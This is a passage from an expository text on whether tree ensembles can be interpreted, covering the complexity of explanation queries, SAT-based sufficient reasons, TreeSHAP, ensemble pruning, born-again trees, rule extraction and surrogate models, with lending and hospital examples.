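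This information describes hepatitis patients as a group and would not help a doctor understand why the forest predicted that a particular patient would die. Brad Efron and David Cox, two statisticians who replied to Breiman's essay, also questioned how useful such information is. Efron noted that when researchers repeated an earlier analysis on resampled data, variable 19 appeared almost as often as variables 12 or 17, and he asked in what sense any of them was "important". Cox argued that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, and that such predictions are more doubtful without some understanding of the underlying process. A lender faces this problem when a recession changes which borrowers default.

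In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) rejects the trade-off behind the grades. When outcomes are noisy, as they are in lending, many different models usually predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin adds that Breiman judged all decision trees by those from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses one split at a time instead of optimising the whole tree. Modern computers can find much better small trees. In the income survey, the ensemble accounted for almost twice as much variation as the four-rule tree, which seems to support Breiman. But ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from the ensemble accounted for 50%, so most of the gain did not require 32,000 rules. If Rudin is right, many lenders could avoid large ensembles, but the ensembles already in use would be no easier to read.

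### Is there a threshold?

Nothing special happens to the workload at any particular number of trees:

| Trees of depth 6 | Rules | Comparisons per prediction | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6 | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 320 | 30 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 1,280 | 120 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 6,400 | 600 | 50 minutes |
| 500 | 32,000 | 3,000 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Researchers have proposed very different limits. Hara and Hayashi suggest calling an ensemble interpretable if it has fewer than ten regions, which two trees of this size could easily exceed. The tentative ceiling of 100 operations would allow five trees. Breiman thought that doctors couldn't interpret fifty. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that even for a computer, explaining many tiny trees can be harder than explaining a few larger ones, so limiting the size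 of each tree wouldn't be enough either.

Sokol and Flach place models on a continuous spectrum rather than dividing them strictly into black boxes and others. Where a model falls depends on the explainee's mental capacity and background knowledge. We can set a threshold only after specifying the person, the task and the time available. An applicant with ten minutes at a bank counter could check a decision made by at most 20 of these trees, and that would leave no time to add up the results. An auditor with a full day could check one made by 500, but would need longer to find out what would reverse it.

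Although the work of reading a tree grows gradually with its size, a reader can come to understand it suddenly. Someone studying the 924-leaf tree for 11 questions might progress slowly, one rule at a time, until they noticed that every path to an approval contains exactly six yes answers. They could then predict any decision the tree makes. To do the same for the model with 101 questions, they would only need to know that approval there takes 51 yes answers.

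## Can a computer answer questions about a forest that a person cannot?

A computer can answer many questions about a forest that a person cannot. In less than a second, it can often find a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the forest's decision, whereas a person might need weeks just to read the trees. However, some questions about large ensembles are too hard for any known algorithm in the worst case. Even a correct answer may be too long for the applicant to use.

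### Interpretability as computing time

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose defining interpretability by how efficiently a computer can answer questions about a model. They imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. When an author asks why the system rejected a paper, the editor could give three kinds of answer:

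- The smallest change that would reverse the decision. For example, the system would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas.
- A sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. For example, the system rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- The share of similar cases with a given outcome. For example, the system accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal.

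Barceló and colleagues treat each kind of answer as the response to a query. They call trees more interpretable than neural networks for a given query if answering it is a fundamentally easier problem for trees. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) more simply calls a model interpretable if a computer can produce an explanation efficiently, and uninterpretable otherwise.

This definition doesn't consider whether a person can understand the model. A computer can answer most queries about a decision tree with a million leaves by quickly scanning the leaves, but nobody could read the tree. The definition also compares whole classes of models, because it depends on how computing time grows with model size. A lender therefore can't use it to determine whether its particular forest is interpretable.

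Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to humans, and don't claim that theirs is the right one. They use it to test common opinions, such as the view that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. Their results support that view but don't rank trees against linear models, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models, while counting the cases with a given outcome is easier for trees.

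### Easy problems, hard problems and counting

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if the time to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Yes-or-no problems of this kind make up the class P, for polynomial time. If the time grows with the square of a model's size, doubling the model quadruples the time. But if every extra feature doubles the time, 100 features take about 10³⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

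The class NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" once someone supplies the right example. One such problem is whether a lender would have approved an applicant if at most three facts had been different. Given an altered application, the computer can check it by running it through the forest, but finding one that would be approved may require a very long search.

For questions in coNP, a quick check can confirm a "no" rather than a "yes". An example is "Do these four facts guarantee a refusal?" A single approved applicant with the same four facts proves that the answer is no.

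The hardest problems in NP and coNP are called NP-complete and coNP-complete. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in both classes. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

Some questions contain one search inside another. To find out whether some set of three facts guarantees a refusal, a computer may have to try many sets and search for a counterexample to each. Problems of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Counting problems, which involve finding how many examples exist rather than whether one exists, belong to #P ("sharp P"). Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those in NP, and that the hardest counting problems are harder still.

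### Questions about one tree

Bassan and colleagues studied five queries, four of which are easy to answer for a single tree. The four-rule loan tree refuses an applicant who earns £20,000, spends 35% of it on debt and has missed three payments.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether income and missed payments alone guarantee the refusal. In a single pass through the leaves, the computer crosses out every leaf that contradicts those two facts. This removes both "approve" leaves, so the two facts are a sufficient reason for the refusal, and the tree would refuse this applicant at any debt share. A person reading the tree could easily miss this reason, because all four rules mention debt share.

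To find the smallest change that would reverse the refusal, the computer counts how many of the applicant's facts would have to change to reach each "approve" leaf. One leaf requires only fewer missed payments, while the other requires both a higher income and a higher debt share. The smallest change is therefore to the missed payments. A set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction is called a contrastive reason, and here missed payments form one on their own.

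Computer scientists call the counting query "counting completions" because it fixes some facts and covers every way to fill in the rest. Suppose the lender fixes only the three missed payments and treats the tests on debt and income as equally likely to come out yes or no. Half of these applicants have a low debt share, and the tree refuses them all. It approves those in the other half who have a high income, which is 25% of these applicants.

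Shapley values are also easy to compute for one tree. The exception is finding the *smallest* sufficient reason, which Barceló and colleagues proved NP-complete even for a single tree. A computer can check any one set of facts quickly, but there may be too many sets to check. Forty facts about an applicant can form more than 800 million sets of ten. In a tree with three features, a person can find the smallest reason by eye.

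### Questions about an ensemble

Crossing out leaves doesn't work as well in a forest. After the computer fixes an applicant's income and missed payments, many of the trees may still have "approve" leaves. It must then check whether one applicant could reach enough of them. For example, an "approve" leaf in one tree may require a debt share below 20%, while one in another tree requires a debt share above 30%, so no applicant can reach both.

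A construction in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows how hard this search can be. Suppose a lender writes down 100 profiles of good borrowers, each with three yes-or-no conditions, such as "owns a home, has a pension and has no car loan". For each profile, the lender builds a small tree that votes to approve only the applicants who match it, then adds 99 trees that always vote to approve. An applicant needs 100 of the 199 votes, so the forest approves anyone who matches at least one profile and refuses everyone else.

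For this forest to refuse someone, that person would have to fail at least one condition in every profile. Deciding whether such a person could exist is a version of satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem. The forest refuses nobody exactly when the empty set of facts is a sufficient reason for approval, so a fast algorithm for checking sufficient reasons in forests would also solve satisfiability.

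Bassan and colleagues proved that all five queries are harder for ensembles than for single trees, assuming that the classes differ as computer scientists believe. The table combines their results with earlier ones:

| Question about a decision | One tree | Ensemble | Ensemble with a fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee it? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
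| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| How many possible applicants with these facts get the same decision? | polynomial | #P-complete | polynomial |
| What is each feature's Shapley value? | polynomial | #P-hard | polynomial |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | still NP-hard |

Neural networks have no such gap, because a computer can quickly combine several networks into one larger network. Explaining an ensemble of networks is therefore the same kind of problem as explaining one network, which is already hard.

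### Smaller trees or fewer trees

Bassan and colleagues found that keeping every tree small isn't enough. In the forest built from profiles, no tree has more than three tests or four leaves, so the difficulty comes from combining the votes.

Limiting the number of trees does help. Suppose there are k trees with m leaves each. A computer can select one leaf from every tree in

m^k ways

The selections that don't contradict themselves are the ensemble's regions. To test whether the given facts are a sufficient reason, the computer looks for a region that fits them but has the opposite decision. To find the smallest change, it looks for the region with the opposite decision that requires the fewest changes. To count completions, it adds up the possible applicants in the relevant regions.

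For any fixed k, this takes polynomial time, but the power grows with every tree:

| Trees with 64 leaves | Selections of leaves | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 262,144 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | about 1.1 billion | about 1 second |
| 10 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
| 500 | a number with 904 digits | out of reach |

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree, so limiting the number of trees does not make it easy. But a lender may be satisfied with a reason from which no fact can be removed, even if a shorter one exists. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) showed that a computer can find such a reason in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed.

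Linear models behave differently. Checking a sufficient reason is easy for one linear model but coNP-complete for an ensemble of just two.

Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners that a few deep trees are easier to explain computationally than many shallow ones. This advice can make the model harder for a person to read. Compare two invented ensembles:

| | 3 trees of depth 12 | 100 trees of depth 2 |
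|---|---|---|
| Rules in the whole model | 12,288 | 400 |
| Comparisons for one applicant | 36 | 200 |
| Selections of leaves | about 7 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

At a billion selections per second, a computer could go through every selection from the three deep trees in just over a minute, but it could never finish those from the shallow trees. An auditor who reads one rule a minute would need about five working weeks to read the deep trees and less than seven hours to read the shallow ones. Each shallow tree also has only four rules, like the loan tree, and depth slowed people down the most when they classified animals in the experiment by Piltaver and colleagues.

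The deep trees have one advantage for readers, because checking a single decision takes 36 comparisons instead of 200. The choice therefore depends on whether the lender expects people to read the model itself or only answers computed from it.

### Why SHAP is fast

The hardness result for Shapley values seems to conflict with everyday practice, since analysts routinely use SHAP software to compute them for ensembles with hundreds of trees. The algorithm, TreeSHAP, comes from *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) and computes the values exactly.

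The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The bracket is the change in that average when feature i is also set to the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, the sum has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 terms.

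The calculation is much shorter when the output is a sum of trees, as in a boosted ensemble's score. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so v splits into one part for each tree, and so does the Shapley value:

φᵢ(whole score) = φᵢ(tree 1) + φᵢ(tree 2) + … + φᵢ(tree B)

The computer can therefore work on one tree at a time. A leaf at depth 6 depends on at most six features, so only 2⁶ = 64 sets of features matter for it, provided the features vary independently. A tree with 64 such leaves has 4,096 pairs of leaf and set, and 500 trees have about two million. TreeSHAP saves more time by not listing the sets individually, which also makes deep trees manageable.

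Bassan and colleagues' hardness result concerns the ensemble's final decision. A lender that approves everyone with a score above 0 turns the sum into a yes or a no, and the Shapley values of that decision don't add up tree by tree. In a random forest, likewise, the share of trees that vote to approve is an average, so its Shapley values are easy to compute, but those of the majority decision are hard to compute.

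The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a boosted ensemble has three trees with one test each, and the lender approves an applicant if the total score is above 0. One applicant passes all three tests. If each test is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the values are:

| Test | Score if passed | Score if failed | Shapley value for the score | Shapley value for the decision |
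|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt share of 40% or less | +3 | −3 | +3 | +0.5 |
| At most one missed payment | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Income of at least £60,000 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The debt test outweighs the other two combined, so missed payments and income can never affect a decision. A SHAP chart of the score would still correctly show them contributing, because they do raise the score. An applicant who read the chart as an explanation of the approval would wrongly conclude that missed payments and income had affected it.

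Bassan and colleagues also assume that features vary independently, as many practical methods do. Income and debt share don't vary independently, so even exact Shapley values computed under this assumption may average over applicants who are unlikely to exist.

### How solvers find reasons

Hardness results describe the worst case. Any fast algorithm would fail on some forests, but the forests that lenders train may be much easier. Having few features also helps. With 16 yes-or-no features, there are only 65,536 possible applicants, and a computer can run them all through the forest.

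For larger problems, Izza and Marques-Silva use a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. They illustrate their method with a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease:

| Tree | Votes for disease if the patient has |
|---|---|
| 1 | blocked arteries and chest pain |
| 2 | poor circulation and a weight above 75 |
| 3 | good circulation and blocked arteries, or poor circulation and chest pain |

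One patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote for disease, so that is the prediction. The computer translates every path into a logical statement, adds a condition that counts the votes, and asks the solver for a patient who shares certain facts with this one but gets the opposite prediction. It starts with all four facts and tries to remove them one at a time:

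1. Without the weight, the solver finds no such patient, because trees 1 and 3 still vote for disease. The computer removes the weight.
2. Without the circulation, tree 3 votes for disease either way, because the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain. The computer removes the circulation too.
3. Without the chest pain, the solver finds a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 70, for whom all three trees vote against disease. The chest pain has to stay.
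4. Without the blocked arteries, the solver finds a patient with good circulation for whom all three trees vote against disease. The blocked arteries have to stay.

Blocked arteries and chest pain are therefore a sufficient reason, and neither can be removed. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains, the number of checks in this method grows only in proportion to the number of features. Each check may be hard, but the computer doesn't have to try every set of facts. But the result may depend on the order in which the computer tries to remove facts, so a shorter reason may exist.

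### Times and lengths on real forests

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their program on 32 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths between 3 and 8. On a laptop, it averaged less than a second per explanation for all but three datasets. They compared it with Anchor, a popular tool that looks for approximate sufficient reasons by testing altered copies of a case. Their program was faster in 8,438 of 8,746 cases, even though, unlike Anchor, it guarantees its explanations.

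Their counts of solver checks also indicate how long the explanations were, since each check that finds a counterexample leaves one more feature in the explanation:

| Dataset | Features | Features in a typical explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21 | about 2 | 0.13 seconds |
| letter | 16 | about 8 | 1.61 seconds |
| spambase | 57 | about 18 | 0.11 seconds |
| ionosphere | 34 | about 22 | 0.03 seconds |
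| karhunen | 64 | about 35 | 2.78 seconds |

A person could easily use an explanation with two features, but 35 is far more than anyone can hold in mind at once, unless many of them form familiar groups. The ionosphere explanations took the least time to compute of the five but were the second longest, so speed is a poor guide to whether a person can use the result.

Boosted ensembles need a different translation because they add up scores instead of counting votes. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) use a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the best solution rather than just any solution. For example, to test whether certain facts guarantee a refusal, it can look for the highest score any applicant with those facts could get. If even that score is too low for approval, the facts guarantee a refusal. The method matched or outperformed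 earlier logic-based explainers on a wide range of datasets.

However, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT and MaxSAT explainers often fail to scale as the trees become deeper and more numerous. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva helped develop both approaches, so they are reporting limits of their own work.

Finding the shortest explanation is difficult in practice as well as in theory. In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) tried to find the smallest sufficient reason for 250 cases from each of 15 datasets. With ten minutes per case, they succeeded for only 10 of the 3,750 cases, all from the same dataset.

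A majoritary reason is an alternative that is easier to compute. It is a set of facts that fixes the votes of a majority of the trees, and removing any fact would leave no majority fixed. The computer can check each tree separately, so it avoids the difficult search for compatible leaves.

A majoritary reason always guarantees the decision, but it may include facts that aren't needed. In one example, three trees recognise *Cattleya* orchids. For one flower, fragrance and pattern of growth are enough to guarantee the result, but every majoritary reason contains three features. With only those two features fixed, at least two trees always vote for *Cattleya*, but which two depends on the other features.

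In theory, a majoritary reason can be longer than a sufficient reason by any number of features, but in the experiments majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter. This may be because Audemard and colleagues tried 50 random orders of removing facts for each majoritary reason and kept the shortest result. The explanations became much shorter when they used a solver to look for the smallest majoritary reasons. For images of handwritten digits with 5,000 features, the solver couldn't finish within ten minutes, but its best result after ten seconds was already significantly shorter than an ordinary sufficient reason.

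### Many correct answers

Ji and Darwiche instead do most of the computation in advance. They convert the forest into a logical circuit from which a computer can quickly list every sufficient reason for a decision. For a forest of 100 trees trained on appendicitis data, the conversion took about 34 minutes for each possible outcome. Listing all the reasons for one patient's result then took a hundredth of a second.

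In 13 of the 19 datasets, a decision had fewer than seven sufficient reasons on average. But for the ionosphere data, a forest of only 16 trees had an average of 761 per decision. All of these reasons are correct and none contains an unnecessary fact, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to give a person.

In every dataset, changing fewer than two features on average was enough to reverse a decision. The person affected might not be able to make the change, since the feature could be their age.

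Researchers sometimes treat such results as explanations in themselves. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that random forests lack interpretability, but adds that large ones can be analysed efficiently by solvers "and so can be explained". The person receiving such an explanation may still not understand it.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a sufficient reason guarantees only the predicted class. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. Two applicants may share a sufficient reason for refusal even though one has an estimated risk of 21% and the other 90%. The reason doesn't show that the first may be close to approval.

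Even short and correct reasons can mislead when someone combines them. In the four-rule loan tree, the applicant who earns £20,000, spends 35% of it on debt and missed three payments has two sufficient reasons for refusal. The first is their income and missed payments, which lead to refusal at any debt share. The second is their debt share and missed payments, which lead to refusal at any income. The tree would approve the loan if both income and debt share changed, to £80,000 and 45%, but the applicant could reasonably conclude from the two reasons that neither matters.

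## Can a large forest be turned into something a person can read?

Analysts can often replace a large forest with a model short enough to read, but the replacement rarely makes exactly the same decisions. A smaller model that does may still have hundreds of rules. Shorter versions give different decisions for some applicants, predict less accurately, or change whenever the data change slightly. Designers of these simplification methods also tend to count rules or leaves instead of testing whether people understand the result.

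### Removing trees without changing a decision

Some trees in an ensemble never affect its decisions. In the boosted ensemble with three one-test trees, the test on debt share outweighed the other two combined. The lender could delete the trees for missed payments and income without changing any decision. But the scores would change, and so would any estimate of risk based on them.

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that shrinks large ensembles automatically. It looks for a small set of trees, with new voting weights, that matches the full ensemble on a list of example cases. It then searches all possible inputs for a case on which the two disagree, adds that case to the list and tries again. When no such case exists, the small ensemble makes the same decision as the original on every possible input.

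Across 11 datasets, the algorithm cut AdaBoost ensembles of 1,000 trees to an average of 79. For COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, 13 trees were enough whether the original ensemble had 100 or 1,000. The check on all possible inputs matters because three older pruning methods that kept the same number of trees agreed with the 1,000-tree ensembles on only 86%, 83% and 35% of test cases.

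McTavish and colleagues' method also preserves the estimated probabilities. It merges trees that make the same decision for every possible input, then rewrites each remaining tree in its smallest form. This removed about 80% of the leaves from an ensemble trained on COMPAS but less than 3% from one trained on breast cancer data. Both approaches still produce an ensemble, so a reader who has 79 trees instead of 1,000 still has to combine their votes.

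### One tree that copies the forest

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as a given forest for every possible input, so the reader has one tree to follow instead of many.

The forest's tests cut the space of possible applicants into small boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same decision. The algorithm works out the depth of the best tree for a large box from the depths for the smaller boxes inside it:

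depth(box) = 0 if the forest makes one decision throughout the box

depth(box) = the smallest value, over all possible cuts, of 1 + max[depth(left part), depth(right part)] otherwise

The forest that approves anyone with at least two good answers out of three can be rewritten as a single tree whose first cut is on debt share. Applicants with a low debt share need one more good answer, and checking for it can take two tests. Applicants with a high debt share need both of the other answers to be good, which can also take two tests to check. The tree's depth is therefore 1 + max(2, 2) = 3. Vidal and colleagues prove that the depth never has to exceed the sum of the original trees' depths, which is also 3 here.

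The number of boxes limits the method. Eight features with nine thresholds each give 10⁸ of the smallest boxes, which combine into about 8 × 10¹³ larger ones. The algorithm reuses earlier results and skips cuts that can't improve on the best tree so far, but the problem is NP-hard, and computing time grew exponentially with the number of features.

Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives the average number of leaves:

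| Dataset | Original forest | Exact tree with the fewest leaves | Exact tree with the least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |
| **Average** | **51** | **227** | **567** | **33** |

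For three of the six datasets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was larger than the original forest. An exact tree could still help someone check one decision. The least-depth trees had an average depth of 9.3, so a decision took at most about nine tests, while the forest needed up to 30 comparisons and a count of the votes. A reader learning the whole policy would usually have been better off with the forest's 51 rules, although those rules don't give decisions on their own.

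Much of the size came from tests that had no training cases on one side, as the last column shows. Many of these tests separated combinations of facts that rarely occur or can't occur, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant. When Vidal and colleagues removed every test with no training cases on one side, average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%.

Pruning also removes the guarantee that the tree always agrees with the forest. The two still agree on every case in the training data, but an applicant with an unusual combination of facts may get a different answer from each. If the lender uses the forest to decide and the pruned tree to explain, this applicant could receive an explanation for a decision the lender didn't make. The lender could avoid the problem by using the pruned tree for both.

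These results concern forests much smaller than the ones lenders use. A forest of 500 deep trees has far more thresholds, and as with the majority vote over 101 questions, the smallest single tree that reproduces it exactly may be too large to store. Vidal and colleagues call their pruned trees simple and interpretable based on their size and depth, but they didn't ask anyone to read them.

### Picking out the forest's rules

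Rule extraction keeps only a few of the forest's rules, so the result is not an exact copy of the forest. A large ensemble contains thousands of candidate rules, and extraction methods differ mainly in how they choose among them.

RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, turns each rule into a column of the table that contains 1 for borrowers who meet its conditions and 0 for everyone else. It then fits a linear model to these columns and the original features:

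prediction = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

Each r is a rule's 0 or 1, each x is an ordinary feature, and b, w and v are numbers the algorithm fits. A penalty on the size of the weights, known as the LASSO, pushes most of them to exactly zero, and the rules with zero weight drop out of the model.

A method called inTrees produces an ordered list instead. It removes unnecessary conditions from the rules, selects the rule with the lowest error, sets aside the borrowers it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies, so each rule depends on the ones above it. If the first rule is "refuse anyone with three or more missed payments" and the second is "approve anyone with an income of at least £60,000", someone who reads only the second will wrongly conclude that the lender approves every high earner.

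Both kinds of list can change a great deal when the training data change slightly. In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) argue that an interpretable model has to be stable as well as simple and accurate. A lender that retrained its model every three months and got a different set of ten rules each time could hardly explain its policy.

SIRUS grows a forest in which the trees can split numerical features only at a few fixed points, such as the income that 10%, 20% or 30% of borrowers fall below. In an ordinary forest, one tree may test for an income of £59,800 and another for £60,150, and these would count as different rules. With fixed points, both trees use the same threshold. SIRUS then counts how often each rule occurs and keeps the most common ones. Bénard and colleagues report accuracy close to that of a random forest and much greater stability than other rule methods. A later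 version for predicting quantities, in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020), matched the accuracy of leading rule algorithms with shorter and more stable lists. However, SIRUS can miss a pattern that matters but appears in few trees.

### A budget for rules and conditions

RuleFit can drop a rule but can't shorten it, so the rules it extracts from deep trees are long. Liu and colleagues designed a method that chooses the rules and their lengths together. It can end a rule at any node on the way to a leaf. For example, it can reduce "debt share above 40%, income below £60,000, two or more missed payments" to its first condition.

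Every node in the ensemble is thus a possible end for a rule. The method solves this problem:

minimise ½·Σ(actual − predicted)² + (1/2γ)·Σw²

subject to Σ a·z ≤ K

For each possible rule, z is 1 if the method selects it and 0 if not, w is its weight in the prediction, and a is how much it counts toward the total limit K. The term with γ discourages large weights. If the method selects a shortened rule, it can't also select a longer version of it from the same tree.

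The analyst decides what counts toward the budget. If every rule counts as 1, a budget of 10 allows ten rules of any length. If each condition in a rule counts as 1, a budget of 10 allows ten rules with one condition each or five with two. The analyst can also count the number of different features in each rule.

An ensemble of 500 trees with depth 6 has up to 63,500 nodes and about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of ten nodes, so a computer can't try them all. Liu and colleagues developed an exact algorithm that rules out most sets without examining them. It chose the best 20 rules from an ensemble of 100 small trees in under two seconds, while a leading commercial solver had not finished after three hours. For the largest ensembles, they use a faster method that improves one tree's rules at a time and doesn't guarantee the best answer. This method also produces lists of many lengths, so the analyst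 can see how much accuracy each extra rule adds. In one example with wind data, accuracy rose quickly up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

The table gives the results for two larger examples, the survey of household income and a hospital dataset on how long patients stay in intensive care. R² is the share of the variation among new cases that a model accounts for:

| Model | R² for household income | R² for length of stay |
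|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Boosted ensemble | 0.55 (500 trees) | 0.32 (1,000 trees) |
| Ten extracted rules | 0.50 | 0.31 |

For income, ten rules recovered about four-fifths of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree. The tree had only four rules, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of extracting rules. Across 25 other datasets, ten rules typically lowered R² by about 10% compared with the full ensemble, for example from 0.60 to 0.54.

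These figures measure how accurately the rules predict actual outcomes, not their fidelity, which is how closely they match the ensemble's predictions. The method's formula for choosing rules doesn't reward fidelity either. Two models with similar R² can still disagree about many individuals. A lender could replace its ensemble with the ten rules, but if it kept using the ensemble, the rules might not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

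Liu and colleagues set out the hospital rules as a scorecard. Here are four of the ten, all based on the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care:

| Conditions | Effect on predicted stay |
|---|---|
| On a ventilator, not first admitted to the cardiac surgery unit, no non-invasive ventilation | +2.35 days |
| On a ventilator, more than 20.85 breaths a minute on average, no metastatic cancer | +1.65 days |
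| Highest plateau pressure (a ventilator reading) of 23.35 or less | −1.82 days |
| Seven or fewer groups of diagnosis codes | −0.85 days |

A patient who meets only the first three sets of conditions on the scorecard has a predicted stay 2.18 days longer than average. A doctor can work this out in a minute or two, while the full ensemble would require 3,000 comparisons.

Being able to add up the scorecard is not enough to understand it. Being on a ventilator appears in four of the ten rules, so no single line gives its effect. A patient can match several rules, whereas in an ordinary tree each patient matches only one, so ten rules on a scorecard may be harder to follow than ten leaves on a tree. The reader also has to know what plateau pressure is.

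A reader who knows how hospitals assign diagnosis codes might also notice a possible problem with using the number of codes as a feature. Hospitals often assign the codes for billing after a patient has left, and patients who stay longer may collect more of them. If that happened here, the number of codes would partly reveal what the model is supposed to predict. The scorecard doesn't show whether this happened, but it lets a doctor or hospital administrator see the feature and ask about it.

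Liu and colleagues compare their scorecard to systems doctors already use, such as APACHE II, which measures how ill a patient is. This makes it plausible that doctors could use the rules, but the evaluation covers only accuracy and the number of rules and conditions.

### Imitating the forest

Another approach is to train a surrogate model on the forest's predictions. If a borrower paid on time but the forest predicted a 12-day delay, the surrogate learns to predict 12 days. It can therefore reproduce the forest's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

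*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 surrogate and rule extraction methods on 11 simulations, in which the researchers knew which variables affected the outcome, and 67 real datasets. Each forest had 500 trees. Most of the surrogate trees had to keep at least 10% of the training cases in every leaf, which limited them to ten leaves.

No method came first on every aim. On the real datasets, the best methods overall were:

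| Aim | When predicting a quantity | When predicting a category |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Use the same variables as the forest | Most representative tree | Most representative tree |
| Use the fewest tests | Artificial representative tree | Artificial representative tree |

SLIM builds a small tree with a separate linear model in each leaf, and it matched the forest's predictions best on 23 of 28 datasets. Counting only its tests understates its complexity, because a SLIM tree with five leaves and ten features has four tests but can contain 50 weights. inTrees, the best method for predicting categories, was among the least accurate for predicting quantities.

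A surrogate can match the forest's predictions closely while using different variables. Suppose that people with high incomes nearly always pay high rents. The forest tests income, but the surrogate tests rent and gives almost the same predictions for past borrowers. An applicant who reads the surrogate might move to a more expensive flat to improve their chance of getting a loan, but their income, and therefore the forest's decision, would stay the same. The surrogate's high fidelity on past borrowers doesn't reveal this problem, because it appears only when someone changes one variable without the other.

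In the simulations, Mairhöfer and colleagues could also check whether each method had picked out the variables that really mattered. One simulation had eight such variables and 92 that were pure noise:

| Method | Real variables used (of 8) | Noise variables used (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Node Harvest (a weighted set of overlapping rules) | 7 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 5 | 0 |
| Linear model | 8 | 22 |
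| Most representative tree | 8 | 92 |

The most representative tree came closest to the forest's own use of variables, because the forest's trees also test noise variables. It still looks like the worst explanation here, and with 671 tests nobody could read it. The rule methods gave a cleaner account of the data but a less accurate one of the forest. A scientist who wants to know what affects the outcome would prefer the rules, but they could mislead an auditor checking whether a forest uses an irrelevant or forbidden variable.

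In the comparison, several methods crashed or ran out of time on some datasets, and Node Harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 datasets it was tried on. Mairhöfer and colleagues also mostly used default settings, and different settings might change the ranking of the methods. They define interpretability as how well an intended user can understand a model, but they measured it by counting tests, conditions and weights.

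### One tree to represent the others

The most representative tree is the tree in the forest that is, on average, closest to all the others. The study measured closeness by comparing how much each tree uses each variable. A test of a variable counts 1 at the root, ½ on the second level, ¼ on the third, and so on. The variable's score is the total of these counts divided by the number of levels.

In the four-rule loan tree, debt share scores 1/2 = 0.5, while missed payments and income score 0.5/2 = 0.25 each. Suppose another tree tests income at the root, then debt share on one side and missed payments on the other. To get the distance, the computer squares the difference for each variable and adds the results:

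(0.5 − 0.25)² + (0.25 − 0.25)² + (0.25 − 0.5)² = 0.125

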